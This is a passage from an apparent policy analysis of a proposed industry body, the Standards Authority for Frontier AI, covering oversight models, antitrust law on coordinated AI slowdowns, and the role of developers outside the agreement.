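Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune on 21 July that momentum was building for such a body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all accepted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. Three rival chief executives had agreed on an outline within weeks, which would be much harder among a hundred firms.

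Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did not get the government's backing. According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry before the government did more. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted the companies to work out standards with the government but saw no consensus among them.

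In mid-September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* first reported the three companies' talks, which had reportedly begun before Amodei's essay on pacing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the plan, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

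According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt the center has enough money and expertise.

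Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both have the technical knowledge, but Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI, whose parent body he helps direct.

| | INPO | Responsible Care, at first | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Inspectors, including staff from other operators | Members themselves | Nobody | Outside testers and certified auditors |
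| Penalty for poor conduct | Shame before peers, costlier insurance | Almost none | None | Not yet set out |
| Regulator behind it | Yes, with power to close plants | General environmental law | None | None |
| Who stays outside | No operator | Many chemical companies | xAI and the Chinese developers, among others | Meta and open-source developers, at first |

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remained undefined. The evidence from the chemical industry suggests that this is the most important gap. Without a law requiring membership, like the one for FINRA, a developer that received a bad report could leave SAFA.

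SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December. The White House accord, signed five days after The Information's report, took over part of SAFA's purpose. SAFA could still add a common rule for who counts as a competent auditor and what the audit must cover, which the accord lacks.

Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A rival has the skill to find flaws and a strong motive to look for them. INPO's use of staff from other operators shows that competent peers can make good inspectors. But a competitor could exaggerate what it finds or learn commercial secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided some of these problems in 2025, when each ran safety tests on models the other had already released.

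### Competition law

The same theory explains when developers can keep a promise to go slowly and when companies can keep prices high. Competition authorities therefore have reason to distrust agreements among rivals to limit output, whatever motive the companies give.

Under the Sherman Act, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their effects, including price-fixing and agreements that do nothing but limit output. Courts judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that an agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to make it legal. Developers would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each decided its own timetable.

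The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society could not justify a ban on competition by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it defended a joint slowdown on the grounds that racing is dangerous.

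Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He saw the combination as a plan to keep newcomers out. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety. However, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

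In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of competition experts. Virtually none wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption, though many thought guidance from the authorities would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that kept out competitors. The Chamber represents businesses, but it chose experts from across the political spectrum.

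Guidance has worked for a related problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the same approach for flaws in AI models, incident reports and defences. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's competition division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and his department was considering new guidance. Guidance would not stop a state or a private company from suing, though a judge might give it some weight.

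The experts are right that existing law lets developers do a great deal, including joint tests and warnings about threats. But these are mainly the parts of Amodei's plan that the companies can already carry out. His second step includes limits on speed, which the 2014 policy does not cover and which courts would be most likely to condemn. Without the government's approval, a developer cannot safely ask its rivals to promise to slow down, but it can lawfully decide on its own to do so, as Anthropic did in November, and hope that they choose to follow.

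Antitrust scrutiny of agreements between competitors also protects the public. If companies agreed to delay new models, they could earn more from old ones while spending less on new ones, and customers could not easily tell whether the companies were being cautious or protecting profits. Antitrust authorities could reduce that danger by approving only agreements that have an end date, use outside evaluators and prohibit discussion of prices.

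### Companies outside the circle

Even a perfect agreement among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would leave other developers free to race. ETV Bharat reports that Meta prefers to leave each company responsible for its own products. Politico reported in September that Zuckerberg also called President Trump and advised him against an industry regulator. Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. He may believe this, but a company that is behind also has the most to gain while the leaders wait.

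Chinese developers have even less reason to join an American scheme. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot impressed the industry with its open-weight model Kimi K3, the same week President Xi signalled continued support for open-source AI. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove many of its safeguards. An agreement to withhold a dangerous capability therefore fails as soon as one developer outside it publishes a model with that capability.

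The further ahead the leading firms are, the longer they can slow down before outsiders catch up. If they are eight months ahead and all stop improving their models, outsiders working at full speed catch up in eight months. If the leaders instead continue at half speed, the outsiders gain half a month on them each month and catch up in 16. Slowing down therefore gives a limited amount of time for safety research. The outsiders may take longer than this, because they learn from the leaders' published work and model outputs, and would have less to copy.

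Bringing in the outsiders would close the leak but make the agreement harder to keep. If defection is detected after one period, three firms must each put a weight of at least 0.67 on the future, while eight must each put nearly 0.88. Several of the newcomers would also have small market shares, which would make them more tempted to defect. Defection by Chinese companies might also take longer to detect, since American evaluators are unlikely to get employee-like access to them.

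Keeping smaller developers out causes a different problem. If the three leaders wrote a demanding standard and persuaded governments or large customers to require it, smaller developers might not be able to afford the tests. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so he is not neutral, but his is a fair objection to any body in which the leaders choose the standards. Hassabis's original proposal partly addressed it by giving open-source developers a place on the staff.

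Nuclear power did not have this difficulty, because nobody could start a reactor without a federal licence and every licence holder had joined INPO. AI developers need no such licence. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. These requirements would bind Meta and any American newcomer whose models reached the same capabilities, but a developer abroad could still publish its weights for Americans to download.
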